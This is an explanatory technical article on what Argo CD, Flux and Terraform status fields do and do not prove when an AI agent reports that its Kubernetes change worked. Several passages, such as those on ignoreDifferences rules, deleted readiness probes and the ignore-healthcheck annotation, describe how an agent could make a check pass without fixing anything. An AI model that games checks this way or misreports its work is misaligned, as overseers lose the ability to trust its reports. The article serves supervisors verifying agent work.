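# Argo CD, Flux and Terraform status as evidence that an AI agent's infrastructure change worked

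## What a reconciler reports and what it means for a change to work

Argo CD, Flux and Terraform are programs that change computing infrastructure to match a description in files. To update a web service or enlarge its database, an engineer edits the files, and the program applies the changes to the running system. Increasingly, an AI agent edits the files instead. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a text editor and a command line. After a change, each program reports a short result, such as "Synced" and "Healthy" in Argo CD, "Ready" in Flux, or "Apply complete" in Terraform. An agent may offer this result as proof that its change worked, and whoever supervises the agent has to judge how much the result proves.

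Whether a reported status shows that a change worked depends on which two things the program compared and on what "worked" means. Explaining both requires some terms from Kubernetes, the open-source system to which Argo CD and Flux apply their changes.

### Kubernetes objects

Kubernetes runs applications on a group of machines called a cluster. An application is packaged as an image with a version tag, and a running copy of an image is a container. The smallest unit that Kubernetes creates and manages is the Pod, which the Kubernetes documentation page *Pods* defines as one or more containers with shared storage and network resources. Pods are disposable, so if a machine fails, Kubernetes deletes its Pods and creates near-identical replacements instead of moving them.

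For that reason people rarely create Pods directly. They write a Deployment, an object that holds a template for the Pods and the number of copies to run. The Deployment creates a ReplicaSet, an object that keeps that number of Pods running. When somebody changes the template, for instance by naming a newer image, the Deployment creates a second ReplicaSet from the new template and replaces the old Pods a few at a time, a process called a rollout. By default, at least 75 per cent of the desired Pods stay up during a rollout, according to Kubernetes' *Deployments*.

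Other programs reach the Pods through a Service, an object that exposes a group of Pods over the network. The Service is necessary because the set of Pods behind an application can change from one moment to the next, according to Kubernetes. Settings are usually kept in a ConfigMap, which stores non-confidential data as key-value pairs. Pods can read this data as environment variables, command-line arguments or files (Kubernetes, *ConfigMaps*).

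Only a change to the Pod template starts a rollout. Editing a ConfigMap, which stores settings separately from the image, doesn't change the template, so the existing Pods keep running. An application that loads its configuration only at startup "will not notice a change", according to Kubernetes' *Updating Configuration via a ConfigMap*.

### An invented example: checkout

In this invented example, an online shop runs a service called checkout in 6 Pods. Some customers' requests time out. Each Pod keeps a pool of up to 10 database connections, so checkout can hold up to 60, and the database accepts up to 200. The shop asks an AI agent to stop the timeouts.

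The agent makes three edits. It raises each Pod's connection pool from 10 to 50 in a ConfigMap and updates the image in the Deployment from version 1.8.2 to 1.8.3. The six Pods could then open 300 connections, more than the database's limit of 200, so the agent also edits a Terraform file to request a larger database that would raise the limit to 400.

The shop asked only for the timeouts to stop. The three edits, a bigger pool, a newer image and a larger database, are the agent's theory of how to stop them.

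### Specification, status and the loop between them

The Kubernetes documentation calls an object a "record of intent". Almost every object has a spec, which describes the desired state, and a status, which describes the current state as the system last recorded it. For checkout's Deployment, the spec holds the image tag and a replica count of 6, and the status holds counts of the Pods that are up to date and available.

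Programs called controllers close the gap. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off until the room is close to the temperature someone has set. A controller likewise reads the spec, compares it with the current state, makes or requests a change, and reports the current state back. This reconciliation loop repeats indefinitely, and a cluster may never reach a stable state.

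The spec changes as soon as somebody writes to it, and the status follows over time. The cluster's acceptance of the edit to 1.8.3 therefore shows only that the spec now contains the new tag. A controller also doesn't have to pass through every version of the spec. Kubernetes' *API Conventions* gives the example of a value that is changed from 2 to 5 and then to 3, where the system may go straight to 3. If another edit soon replaces an agent's edit, the agent may therefore look for traces of a state the system never entered.

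Much of a status consists of conditions. A condition is a named entry, such as Ready or Available, with the value True, False or Unknown, and usually a reason and a message. A missing condition counts as Unknown. True is a good sign for Ready but would be a bad one for MemoryExhausted, so it is a mistake for a script to wait until every condition is True.

A Deployment can show both Available and Progressing as True when its new version isn't running. The Kubernetes documentation gives an example in which someone mistypes an image tag, so the one new Pod cannot download its image while three Pods of the old version keep running. Available is True because enough Pods are up, whatever their version. Progressing is True both during a rollout and after a successful one, and only the condition's reason distinguishes the two. The reason is NewReplicaSetAvailable when the rollout is complete. If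 a rollout stalls past a deadline, Progressing turns False, and Kubernetes takes no further action. Once a rollout has completed, Progressing stays True until the next one starts, even if Pods later become unavailable.

### Generation and observed generation

A status can also be out of date, so Kubernetes numbers the versions of an object's spec. The object's generation is the number of its current spec, and it increases whenever the spec changes. The observed generation is the number of the spec the controller had last acted on when it wrote the status. Individual conditions can also have an observed generation. In an example from Kubernetes' *Condition*, an object is at generation 12 but one of its conditions is based on generation 9, so that condition is out of date.

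Suppose the agent's image edit takes checkout's Deployment from generation 7 to generation 8. While the observed generation is still 7, healthy conditions apply to the old version, 1.8.2. Once both numbers are 8, the controller has observed the edit, but the rollout may have barely begun. The rest of the status can be trusted only if the numbers match, and a match alone is little evidence that the change worked.

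Deployments have had this numbering for years, but it became stable for Pods only in the release described in *Kubernetes v1.35* (Bhende, Negi and colleagues, 2025). Before that, users had no reliable way to verify that the kubelet, the program that runs Pods on each machine, had processed a change to a Pod's spec. The Kubernetes design document *KEP-5067* explains that a Pod's observed generation records the kubelet's acknowledgement of the new spec, which may come before the kubelet has carried out the change. If somebody changes the image of an existing Pod, its status can show the new observed generation beside the old image until the kubelet has downloaded the new image and updated the container.

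Two gaps remain. A generation counts edits to one object inside the cluster and isn't tied to a Git commit. A ConfigMap has neither a spec nor a status, so it has no field where a controller could record that checkout has started using the new pool size.

### Readiness probes

Whether a Pod counts as ready depends largely on a readiness probe, a test that the kubelet runs on a container every 10 seconds by default. While the probe fails, the Pod gets no traffic from its Services. Whoever writes the Deployment chooses the test, and it can be weak. An HTTP probe passes on any response code from 200 to 399, whatever the response contains. A TCP probe passes if the port is open, even if the application closes the connection immediately. If there is no probe, the result is always Success. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes these rules and suggests that if an application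 can't work without a back-end service, its readiness probe should check that service too.

By default, Kubernetes marks a ready container as not ready only after it fails its readiness probe three times in a row. A Pod can therefore fail the probe for about twenty seconds and still count as ready, and a fault that affects one request in twenty may never cause three failures in a row.

### Argo CD, Flux and Terraform as reconcilers

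The desired state is the configuration specified in the files, and the live state is the configuration and status that the cluster or cloud provider currently reports. A reconciler is a program that compares the two and acts to remove any difference.

Argo CD and Flux usually take the desired state from Git, a system that stores every version of a set of files. Each stored version is called a commit, and the revision is the exact commit or artifact version that a reconciler read or applied. Changing a system by committing to Git and letting a reconciler apply the commit is called GitOps. OpenGitOps, a standards project whose founding members include Amazon, GitHub and Red Hat, lists four principles. The desired state must be declarative, which means that it describes a result without specifying the steps. It must be stored with a complete version history that cannot be altered. Software must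 pull it automatically from the source. Software must also "continuously observe actual system state and attempt to apply the desired state", though the attempt may fail.

For checkout, this produces a chain of loops. Argo CD or Flux reads the commit and writes the new image tag into the Deployment's spec. The Deployment's controller treats that spec as its own desired state and creates a ReplicaSet, the ReplicaSet's controller creates Pods, and the kubelets start containers. Each program can finish its part correctly while the next is stuck.

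Terraform, which can create a database through a cloud provider, works in single runs. When someone starts it, it compares the files with its stored record and with what the provider reports, makes the changes, prints a result and exits. If an engineer shrinks the database by hand the next day, Terraform doesn't detect the change until somebody runs it again, and the log from the earlier run still contains "Apply complete". Argo CD and Flux run in a loop, so either can detect a manual edit to checkout's Deployment on a later pass.

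### Six claims in "the change worked"

An agent that reports success is making several claims at once, and they can come apart:

1. **The intended edit is in the desired state.** The pool size is 50, in the ConfigMap that checkout actually uses, on the branch that the reconciler follows.
2. **The reconciler read that revision.** Argo CD or Flux has fetched the agent's commit and is not still working from the one before. Terraform ran on the edited file.
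3. **The reconciler applied all of it.** The ConfigMap, the Deployment and the database order all went through.
4. **The platform finished the rollout.** All 6 Pods run version 1.8.3, all are available and no old Pod is left. The cloud provider has finished resizing the database.
5. **The application now does what was wanted.** Customers' requests to checkout no longer time out.
6. **It goes on doing so.** The timeouts stay away under Friday evening's traffic, and nobody's later change brings them back.

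No status covers the whole list. Argo CD's sync status, which compares files with the cluster, is evidence about whether the reconciler read and applied the revision (claims 2 and 3). Argo CD's health status is evidence about the rollout (claim 4). Flux's Ready condition covers reading and applying, and it covers the rollout only if someone has configured it to. Terraform's "Apply complete" covers the changes planned in one run and is not evidence about the Pods.

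None of them can confirm the first claim, because a reconciler uses the files as its standard of correctness. If the agent types 5 where it meant 50, a reconciler that installs 5 everywhere has done its job. They can't confirm the fifth either, unless somebody has built a test of the application into the rollout. For the sixth, Argo CD and Flux keep recomputing their statuses, which helps to show that the configuration is still in place, but not that customers can still pay.

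A later claim can also be true when earlier ones are false. The timeouts might stop (claim 5) because traffic fell overnight, before the reconciler had read the agent's commit. Crediting the change therefore requires both the reconciler's record and a measurement of the timeouts.

### Why the record is better evidence than the agent's report

When an agent says the rollout succeeded, it is reporting on its own work. It may have looked at the wrong cluster, read the output too early, or inferred success from seeing no error. The reconciler's record comes from another program, which made its own comparison and has no stake in the agent's task.

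Kubernetes supports this separation by ignoring any status values in ordinary requests to create or replace an object. It also recommends giving users write access to the spec but read-only access to the status, and controllers the reverse. An agent with a user's permissions therefore can't set `Available: True` itself, though this protection weakens if an administrator has given the agent wider rights. A supervisor benefits only by reading the status from the cluster, because a status pasted into the agent's summary is still the agent's own report.

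The independence has another limit that permissions do not remove, because the agent writes the spec, which contains much of the standard the controllers apply. For example, the readiness probe is part of the Pod template. If an agent deletes a failing probe, perhaps because it believes the probe is faulty, the Pods count as ready as soon as their containers run, and the controllers would accurately record them as ready.

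Even with a good probe and strict permissions, the record covers only revisions, objects and Pods. It doesn't show how long a customer waited to pay, because the checkout service's Deployment has no status field for that.

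## What Argo CD means by Synced

An Argo CD Application is an object that names a folder in a Git repository, the branch or other revision to follow, and the cluster to deploy to. Suppose one Application follows the main branch and covers checkout's Deployment, ConfigMap and Service. Argo CD reports this Application as Synced when it finds no difference that counts between the files at a particular commit and the objects in the cluster. What Synced proves therefore depends on which commit Argo CD compared and which differences count.

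### The comparison, step by step

Argo CD first resolves the branch name to an exact commit, then renders the manifests, or descriptions of Kubernetes objects, from that commit. Manifests can be plain YAML files, but many teams use Helm, which fills in templates, or Kustomize, which combines a base set of files with changes for each environment. According to Argo CD's *FAQ*, Argo CD uses Helm only to render manifests, not to install them, so Helm's own commands can't confirm a deployment.

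The same commit doesn't always render to the same objects. According to Argo CD's upgrade guide *v3.4 to 3.5*, Argo CD 3.5 and later render every chart (a package of Helm templates) with Helm 4, even if the Application specifies Helm 3. Upgrading Argo CD can therefore change the desired state without any edit in Git.

If two manifests describe the same object, Argo CD keeps the last one and adds a warning to the Application. If an agent edited the first of two copies of checkout's ConfigMap, Argo CD would ignore the edit and could still report the Application as Synced.

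Next, Argo CD loads the live objects and pairs each one with the manifest of the same kind, namespace and name. It normalises both sides, which includes removing the fields that its settings exclude from comparison, and then looks for differences. Argo CD's *Diff Strategies* describes two current methods:

- The default method uses the manifest, the live object and an annotation on the live object that holds the configuration from the last time somebody applied it. The annotation shows whether a field that is missing from Git used to be there. If it did, its presence in the live object is a difference. If it didn't, some other program or person set the field, and Argo CD leaves it alone.
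- The server-side method sends each manifest to Kubernetes as a dry run, which stores nothing, and compares the reply with the live object. Argo CD uses it for Applications that have turned on Server-Side Apply, a newer way of merging changes. The cluster's own validation rules take part in the dry run, so this method can expose an invalid edit before a sync, though not for an object that doesn't exist yet.

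According to its source code, Argo CD marks the Application OutOfSync if any object that counts toward the status differs from its manifest, is missing from the cluster, or exists in the cluster but no longer in Git. If there is no such object, the status is Synced. If Argo CD couldn't load the manifests or the live objects, the status is Unknown.

When Argo CD fails to get the manifests from the repository, it abandons routine comparisons for a grace period and keeps the previous status. An Application can therefore still show Synced during that period even though Argo CD can't read Git.

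### Sync status, operation phase and operation revision

A comparison changes nothing in the cluster. The program that applies the manifests is also Argo CD, but it does so in a separate operation, the sync, and keeps a separate record of it. An agent that reads an Application's status will find three fields that are easy to confuse:

- The **sync status** gives the result of the latest comparison, and its revision is the commit used in that comparison.
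- The **operation phase** describes the most recent sync: Running, Succeeded, Failed or Error. Error usually means that Argo CD couldn't carry out the operation, for instance because it couldn't find the cluster. Failed usually means that the sync ran and an object or a rule stopped it.
- The **operation revision** is the commit that the most recent sync set out to apply.

Argo CD records the operation revision before it applies anything, so a sync that failed on its first object still has the agent's commit as its operation revision. Argo CD adds an entry to the Application's history only after a sync has succeeded, and only if the sync covered the whole Application and was not a dry run.

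In the table, A is the commit before the agent's, B is the agent's commit, and C is a colleague's later commit.

| Situation | Sync status and revision | Operation phase | Operation revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argo CD hasn't fetched B yet | Synced, A | Succeeded | A |
| Argo CD has compared B but not started a sync | OutOfSync, B | Succeeded | A |
| The sync of B is under way | OutOfSync, B | Running | B |
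| The sync of B failed | OutOfSync, B | Failed | B |
| The sync of B worked | Synced, B | Succeeded | B |
| C then changes only a README file | Synced, C | Succeeded | B |
| Instead of C, somebody edits the live Deployment by hand | OutOfSync, B | Succeeded | B |

Argo CD starts an automated sync only if the comparison result is OutOfSync. In the README case, commit C changes no manifest, so the status stays Synced and no automated sync starts. The sync revision moves to C, but the operation revision stays at B. A script that requires the same commit in both fields would therefore reject a deployment that is in order. If it read only the phase, it would accept the first row, where the agent's commit hasn't arrived.

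By default, Argo CD retries a failing automated sync up to five times within the same operation. After that, it makes no further automatic attempt at the same commit with the same parameters. The Application then stays OutOfSync until somebody pushes a new commit or starts a sync by hand, so an agent that simply waits may wait indefinitely.

If the self-heal setting is on, Argo CD responds to the manual edit by applying B again, after five seconds by default. If it is off, the edit stays and the Application remains OutOfSync, although the last operation still shows Succeeded.

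### Synced to the wrong commit

Octopus Deploy sells release-management software, including a product that commits changes to Git for Argo CD to apply. It had to solve the same problem as an agent's supervisor. Octopus used to treat a deployment step as complete once it had pushed the commit, which shows only that the edit is in the desired state. From version 2026.1, a step can instead wait until the Applications have synced the change and are healthy. Lin explains in *Verified Argo CD deployments* that Argo CD's sync status was not enough for this because Argo CD has no record of which change Octopus intended.

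Lin works through five scenarios:

1. Octopus makes commit 97A2, and Argo CD fetches and applies it. Argo CD and Octopus both report that the Application is in sync.
2. Octopus makes commit 97A2, and Argo CD has fetched but not applied it. Both report out of sync. The delay may be brief, or it may last because automated sync is off or because a sync window, a schedule that restricts when syncs may run, is blocking it.
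3. Octopus makes commit 8DEF, but Argo CD still treats the earlier 97A2 as the latest. Argo CD reports in sync. Octopus reports "Git drift", its own term for a case in which the commit that Argo CD is using lacks the intended change.
4. Octopus makes commit 97A2, another process overwrites the change in commit 1123, and Argo CD applies 1123. Argo CD reports in sync, and Octopus reports Git drift.
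5. Octopus makes commit 97A2, another process makes an unrelated change in commit 1124, and Argo CD applies 1124. Both report in sync.

In the third scenario, Synced refers to a commit older than the agent's, which waiting usually fixes. Waiting won't help in the fourth, because Synced refers to a commit newer than the agent's. For example, the agent might have changed checkout's image tag from 1.8.2 to 1.8.3, and a colleague might have changed it back a few minutes later. An agent that checked only for Synced would then report a version that no Pod is running.

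Finding the agent's commit in the history of the commit that Argo CD applied doesn't show that the agent's change is still in place. The agent's commit is in that history in both the fourth and fifth scenarios, because a later commit keeps its predecessors in its history even when it undoes their work. According to Lin, Octopus's developers started with this check but dropped it when they realised they would have to inspect the files anyway.

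Octopus now compares file contents in one of two ways. When it has updated image tags, it saves each edit as a JSON patch, an instruction to set a value at a given place in a file. To check the edit later, it reapplies the patch to the files at the commit Argo CD is using. If that changes anything, somebody has overwritten the edit. When Octopus has generated whole manifests, it stores a hash of each file and compares it with the hash of the current file. If Argo CD is on exactly the commit that Octopus made, Octopus can skip the comparison.

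Both methods can raise false alarms. A JSON patch finds its target by position, so it may no longer fit after somebody restructures the manifest, even if the right image tag is still there. Lin's remedy is to deploy again. A hash is stricter still, because adding a comment to a generated file changes the hash without changing any setting.

Checking the edited file would also miss an override in another file. Suppose the agent sets the tag to 1.8.3 in checkout's base file, and a Kustomize file for the production environment sets it to 1.8.2. The agent's edit is intact and Argo CD reports Synced at the right commit, but production runs 1.8.2. Only the rendered manifest or the live Deployment shows the discrepancy.

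### How soon Argo CD reads a new commit

By default, Argo CD polls Git every 120 seconds plus a random delay of up to 60 seconds, so it can take three minutes to detect a commit. Unless something else triggers a refresh, an agent that checks the status one minute after pushing has at least an even chance of seeing the result for the previous commit.

A Git host can send Argo CD a message, called a webhook, after each push, which removes the wait for the next poll, according to Argo CD's *Webhook Configuration*. Some teams that use webhooks poll less often to save computing power, and Argo CD's documentation suggests intervals such as 15 minutes or an hour for them. If a webhook is lost, Argo CD can keep reporting the old commit as Synced for that long. Setting the interval to 0 turns polling off. The documentation advises against this because, after a lost webhook, Argo CD would not detect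 the new commit until another webhook arrived or someone refreshed it manually.

A recent status update doesn't prove that Argo CD has checked Git recently. Argo CD's *Reconcile Optimization* says that an Application is also refreshed when one of its objects changes in the cluster. Such a refresh can reuse the commit from the previous comparison. The `reconciledAt` field is a better indication of when Argo CD last checked Git, because after the first comparison Argo CD updates this field only when comparing against the latest revision.

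Instead of waiting, an agent can request a refresh, which makes Argo CD resolve the branch to a commit again, or a hard refresh, which also discards the cached manifests. The agent should still compare the sync revision with its own commit afterwards, because a refresh doesn't rule out the fourth scenario.

### What the comparison leaves out

When Argo CD decides whether an Application is Synced, it mostly ignores fields that Git doesn't set, judging by how its default comparison method treats them. If checkout's manifest has no memory limit and an engineer adds one by hand that is too low, containers may run out of memory and crash while the Application stays Synced.

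Since version 3.0, Argo CD also ignores the status part of every object by default. Earlier versions did so only for definitions of new object types, and the upgrade guide *v2.14 to 3.0* records the change. This is reasonable because controllers write the status, but it means that a Deployment with no available Pods can be Synced. The separate health status is meant to catch that.

Administrators can exclude further fields with the `ignoreDifferences` setting. According to Argo CD's *Diffing Customization*, a rule can name a field by its path, select items in a list with an expression, or exclude every field that a given program manages. A rule can apply to one object, one Application, or everything an Argo CD installation manages. An agent with write access to the Application could add such a rule and turn OutOfSync into Synced without changing the cluster. Argo CD copies the Application's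 own rules into the record of each comparison, where a supervisor can read them, but rules for the whole installation are in Argo CD's own configuration.

Whole objects can be missing from the comparison too:

- Argo CD compares checkout's Deployment with Git, but not the ReplicaSets and Pods that the Deployment creates.
- Hooks, which are jobs that run at set points of a sync, don't count towards the sync status.
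- Argo CD can exclude kinds of object entirely. Since version 3.0 the default list includes EndpointSlices, which hold the network addresses behind a Service.
- Objects that belong to no Application don't count. Argo CD can list these orphaned resources, but somebody has to turn that feature on.

The larger database that the agent requested through Terraform is outside the cluster, so checkout's Application can be Synced while the database still has its old connection limit.

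### Autoscaled replica counts

Argo CD is often configured to ignore the number of Pods. Suppose Git sets checkout to 6 replicas, and an autoscaler, a controller that adds Pods as load rises, increases the number to 14. Without an ignore rule, Argo CD would report OutOfSync and, if self-heal were on, set the number back to 6.

A rule that ignores the replica count restores Synced, but by default it affects only the comparison. Argo CD's *Sync Options* explains that a sync still applies the value in Git. If the agent pushes its image edit on Friday evening, the sync also cuts checkout from 14 Pods to 6, until the autoscaler adds more. Setting `RespectIgnoreDifferences=true` prevents this by copying the live value into the manifest before Argo CD applies it. The option has no effect when Argo CD first creates an object, because there is no live value to copy. Leaving the replica count out of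 Git is a simpler way to avoid the conflict.

The ignore rule can also hide a change that was never applied, which matters more for verification. Suppose the autoscaler has been removed but the rule remains, and an agent commits a change from 6 replicas to 10. Argo CD fetches the commit, ignores the only difference and reports Synced at the agent's own commit. The status never became OutOfSync, so no automated sync starts. Without `RespectIgnoreDifferences`, the new number waits until some other change starts a sync. With the option on, Argo CD replaces 10 with the live 6 even during that sync. The edited file and the sync revision are both correct, so checking them with Octopus's method would not reveal the problem either. Somebody has to read the replica count in the live Deployment to catch it.

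### OutOfSync although the change is in place

Argo CD can also report OutOfSync when the live object is equivalent to the manifest. Kubernetes rewrites some values when it stores them, so `1000m` of processor time in a manifest becomes `1` in the live object, and `3072Mi` of memory becomes `3Gi`. Argo CD may treat these equal quantities as different.

Argo CD's documentation lists several more reasons why an Application can be OutOfSync straight after a successful sync. A Helm template may generate a random string that differs every time Argo CD renders the template. A controller may reorder a list or alter an object after Argo CD has applied it. An object removed from Git may still be in the cluster because pruning, which would delete it, is off. In that last case automated sync doesn't start, since it would have nothing to do.

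An agent that treats every OutOfSync as a failure may keep editing a change that already works. Dismissing OutOfSync as noise is no safer, because the agent may miss a real mistake. An unknown field in a manifest also causes a lasting OutOfSync, because Kubernetes drops the field when it stores the object. If the field is unknown because the agent misspelled a setting's name, the status is correct and the setting isn't in place.

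The Application's status lists each object separately, and one mismatch makes the whole Application OutOfSync. The agent can check whether checkout's Deployment is among the objects that differ, and then read the difference. A difference between `1000m` and `1` needs no repair, because both mean the same amount of CPU. If the agent hides it with an ignore rule for the whole CPU setting, Argo CD will also stop reporting real changes to that setting.

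## How Argo CD decides that an application is Healthy, Progressing or Degraded

Argo CD computes health separately from sync status. It gives each object a health status, using a rule for that kind of object, and then combines the results into one status for the whole Application. It reads only what Kubernetes has stored about each object, chiefly the status that the object's controller wrote, and sends no requests to the running application. Flux makes a similar calculation with a different library.

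Argo CD can give an object one of six health statuses, and pkg.go.dev's *health* (2022) lists their definitions from the source code. An object is Progressing if it isn't healthy but could still become so, even if it has made no recent progress. It is Degraded if its status shows a failure or if it didn't become healthy within some time limit. Suspended objects are paused, Missing ones aren't in the cluster, and Unknown means that the health assessment failed. Healthy is defined only as "100% healthy", so its meaning depends on the rule for each kind of object.

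### Deployments

Argo CD's *Resource Health* gives two requirements for a healthy Deployment. The observed generation must equal the current one, and the number of updated Pods must equal the number requested. The source code tests more than this. Argo CD goes through the following tests in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If somebody has paused the Deployment, it is Suspended.
2. If the observed generation is lower than the current generation, it is Progressing.
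3. If its Progressing condition has the reason ProgressDeadlineExceeded, it is Degraded.
4. If fewer Pods use the current template than the spec requests, it is Progressing.
5. If Pods from an older template remain, it is Progressing.
6. If some Pods with the current template aren't available, it is Progressing.
7. Otherwise, it is Healthy.

By default, Kubernetes counts a Pod as available as soon as it is ready, however little its readiness probe tests. The `minReadySeconds` setting requires a new Pod to stay ready for a given number of seconds first, but its default is 0.

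Argo CD tests whether a Deployment is paused before it checks the Pods, so a paused Deployment is Suspended even if all its Pods have crashed. If an agent edits the image of a paused Deployment, no rollout starts, and the health status stays Suspended. The generation test comes before the deadline test, so a corrective edit can change the status from Degraded to Progressing before any new Pod has started. A Deployment with 0 requested Pods passes every test and is Healthy, even though no Pods are running.

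Suppose the agent mistypes checkout's new image tag as 1.8.33, and no such image exists. The shop uses the default limits on a rollout, which are 25 per cent extra Pods and 25 per cent unavailable Pods. A quarter of 6 is 1.5, and Kubernetes rounds this up to 2 extra Pods and down to 1 unavailable Pod. The rollout then goes roughly as follows:

| Time | In the cluster | Deployment's health |
|---|---|---|
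| 14:00:00 | Argo CD writes the mistyped tag into the spec. The generation is 8, and the observed generation is still 7. | Progressing |
| 14:00:01 | The Deployment's controller creates a ReplicaSet with 3 new Pods and removes 1 of the 6 old Pods. | Progressing |
| 14:00:10 | The kubelets can't download the image. The 5 remaining old Pods keep serving customers. | Progressing |
| 14:10:01 | The rollout has made no progress for 600 seconds. The controller sets the Progressing condition to False, with the reason ProgressDeadlineExceeded. | Degraded |

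For ten minutes, the Deployment's health looks the same as it would during a successful rollout. But Argo CD marks a Pod as Degraded when the Pod can't download its image, so an agent that reads the health of individual Pods can find the mistake within the first minute or so.

Checkout is still up while the application is Degraded at 14:10, because five old Pods are still processing payments. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the controller keeps working on a Deployment after the deadline has passed, so if somebody publishes an image with that tag, the rollout can still finish and the application can leave Degraded.

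The 600 seconds are the default value of the `progressDeadlineSeconds` field, which limits how long a rollout can go without progress, not its total length. Each new Pod that becomes available restarts the count, so a rollout that gained one Pod every nine minutes could take most of an hour without becoming Degraded. Kubernetes doesn't measure progress while a Deployment is paused.

Once a rollout has completed, the deadline no longer applies. If all six Pods start failing their readiness probes at 18:00, Argo CD reports the Deployment as Progressing under the sixth test until the outage ends, the same status it gives an ordinary rollout. The Deployment's own Progressing condition helps to distinguish the two, because its reason is NewReplicaSetAvailable during the outage, though the same reason also appears while an autoscaler is adding Pods.

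### Other kinds of object

Argo CD applies similar tests to StatefulSets, which give each Pod a stable identity, and to DaemonSets, which run a Pod on each machine. Kubernetes has no progress deadline for either kind, so a stuck rollout stays Progressing. The table gives the rules for other common kinds.

| Kind | Purpose | Healthy when | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pod with restart policy Always | Runs containers indefinitely | The Pod is ready | Degraded if a container has terminated or is in an error state, such as repeated crashes |
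| Pod with restart policy Never or OnFailure | Runs a task to completion | The task has succeeded | Progressing while it runs, Degraded if it fails |
| Service | Exposes Pods over the network | Always, except that the LoadBalancer type needs an external address | Progressing until the LoadBalancer type has an address |
| Ingress | Routes web traffic from outside the cluster to Services | Its status lists at least one hostname or IP address | Progressing until then |
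| Job | Runs a task once | The task has succeeded | Progressing while it runs, Degraded if it fails, Suspended if its spec suspends it |
| CronJob | Starts Jobs on a schedule | The last Job succeeded | Degraded if the last Job failed |
| PersistentVolumeClaim | Requests storage | Kubernetes has bound it to a volume | Progressing while it waits |

Several of these rules test very little. Checkout's Service has no external address, so it is always Healthy. If the agent misspelled the label that the Service uses to find its Pods, the Service would not send traffic to any Pods but would still be Healthy.

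Argo CD normally reports an object that Kubernetes is deleting as Progressing, with a message listing its finalizers, the clean-up steps that must finish before the object disappears. If one of those steps is stuck, the object can stay Progressing indefinitely.

### From the objects to the Application

An Application's health is the worst health among the objects that its manifests describe. From best to worst, the statuses are Healthy, Suspended, Progressing, Missing, Degraded and Unknown. If checkout's Deployment is Progressing and its Service is Healthy, the Application is Progressing.

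Argo CD's *Resource Health* page has changed its example of an Application with one Missing and one Degraded object. The 3.0 version lists the Application's health as Missing, even though it ranks Degraded as less healthy than Missing. The current version keeps that ranking but lists the result as Degraded, which follows from the rule that an Application takes the worst health status among its objects.

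Since version 3.4, a Missing object usually doesn't affect an Application's health. According to Argo CD's *v3.3 to 3.4*, an Application is now Missing only if all its objects are missing, for instance before the first sync. Otherwise, its health is the worst health among the objects that exist. The one exception is a health check that explicitly returns Missing for an existing object. Before 3.4, the effect of a missing object depended on whether its kind had a health check.

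As a result, an Application with one Missing and one Healthy object is now Healthy, and Argo CD's automated tests confirm this with a pair of Pods. If somebody deleted checkout's Deployment, the Service and the ConfigMap would remain, and the Application would be Healthy with no Pod running. Its sync status would be OutOfSync, and according to the upgrade guide, anyone who relied on health to detect missing objects should check for OutOfSync instead. An agent that waits only for Healthy could accept a deployment whose main object doesn't exist.

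An Application with no objects is also Healthy, according to the same tests. This may explain why a newly installed Application has the sync status Unknown but the health status Healthy in an exercise from *Kubelings*, a Kubernetes course by iximiuz Labs.

### Why a child's health doesn't pass to its parent

Checkout's ReplicaSets and Pods aren't in Git, so they don't count directly toward the Application's health. Argo CD calculates each object's health only from information in that object, so it doesn't pass their health up to the Deployment either.

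In an example from Argo CD's documentation, a Deployment has two ReplicaSets. One ReplicaSet and its Pod are healthy and the other ReplicaSet and its Pod aren't, but the Deployment and the Application are both Healthy. This is deliberate, according to the documentation, because a child's health may be irrelevant to its parent's.

Problems with Pods can still affect a Deployment's health by changing the Pod counts in the Deployment's own status. This is why the Deployment in the failed rollout to 1.8.33 is Progressing at 14:05 while three of its Pods are Degraded.

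Custom resources, which are kinds of object that an add-on defines, may lack these numbers. Suppose an add-on lets the shop request a message queue through a custom resource, and the add-on's controller creates a second custom resource for the queue's storage. If the storage fails and the controller doesn't record the failure in the first object's status, the first object and the Application can both remain Healthy. To fix this, the controller has to write the storage's health into the first object's status, and the first object's health check has to read it.

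### Objects that don't count

Argo CD has no built-in health check for ConfigMaps, and it leaves out objects without a check when it works out an Application's health. Red Hat's Gerald Nunn describes this slightly differently in a 2025 post on alerts, writing that Argo CD automatically uses Healthy where no check exists. Either way, a ConfigMap can't worsen the Application's health. The agent's new connection pool size is in a ConfigMap, so a Healthy Application isn't evidence that checkout can use the new value.

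The same applies to a custom resource without a check, even if its own status records a failure. One example is the DeploymentConfig, a relative of the Deployment in OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. According to a request in Red Hat's issue tracker, Argo CD always reported a DeploymentConfig as Healthy, whatever the state of its rollout. Red Hat then added a check modelled on the one for Deployments. According to Red Hat, a DeploymentConfig with 0 requested Pods then stayed Progressing indefinitely, a fault that a later release fixed.

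Argo CD leaves some objects out of an Application's health even though their kind has a health check. For example, a failed Job that ran as a hook doesn't change the Application's health. Since version 1.8, Argo CD has also had no health check for Applications contained in other Applications, unless an administrator restores it.

Anyone who can edit a manifest can exclude an object from the application's health check by adding the annotation `argocd.argoproj.io/ignore-healthcheck: "true"`. This is useful when the object's failures don't matter to the application. But if the annotation were on checkout's Deployment, Argo CD could report the Application as Healthy even though the rollout had failed. A supervisor reading the agent's commit should look for this annotation, because it changes what counts as Healthy without fixing anything.

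### Custom checks in Lua

Administrators and contributors can write health checks for further kinds in Lua, a small scripting language. The documentation's example is for a Certificate, a custom resource of cert-manager, an add-on that obtains the certificates websites use for encryption. This shorter script follows the same logic:

```lua
local result = { status = "Progressing", message = "No result yet" }
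local conditions = (obj.status or {}).conditions or {}
for _, c in ipairs(conditions) do
  if c.type == "Ready" and c.status == "True" then
    result = { status = "Healthy", message = c.message }
  elseif c.type == "Ready" and c.status == "False" then
    result = { status = "Degraded", message = c.message }
  end
end
return result
```

Argo CD passes the live object to the script as `obj`. The script returns Healthy if the object's Ready condition is True, Degraded if it is False, and Progressing if it is Unknown or absent.

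The script depends entirely on cert-manager's controller to write an accurate condition. It also ignores the observed generation, so its result may be out of date shortly after an edit. Argo CD's guidelines recommend using the observed generation in a health check if the controller records it correctly.

Argo CD's repository includes many such scripts, and each must come with test cases. Contributors write them for kinds that other projects define and can change. According to the Argo CD documentation, its maintainers don't have full expertise in all these kinds, and they may ask a contributor to have the other project's maintainers review a complicated check. New releases add checks (version 3.2 added 24), so an upgrade can change an Application's health without any change in Git or in the application.

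An administrator can also put a script in Argo CD's configuration that overrides any built-in check, including the one for Deployments, so Healthy can mean different things at different companies.

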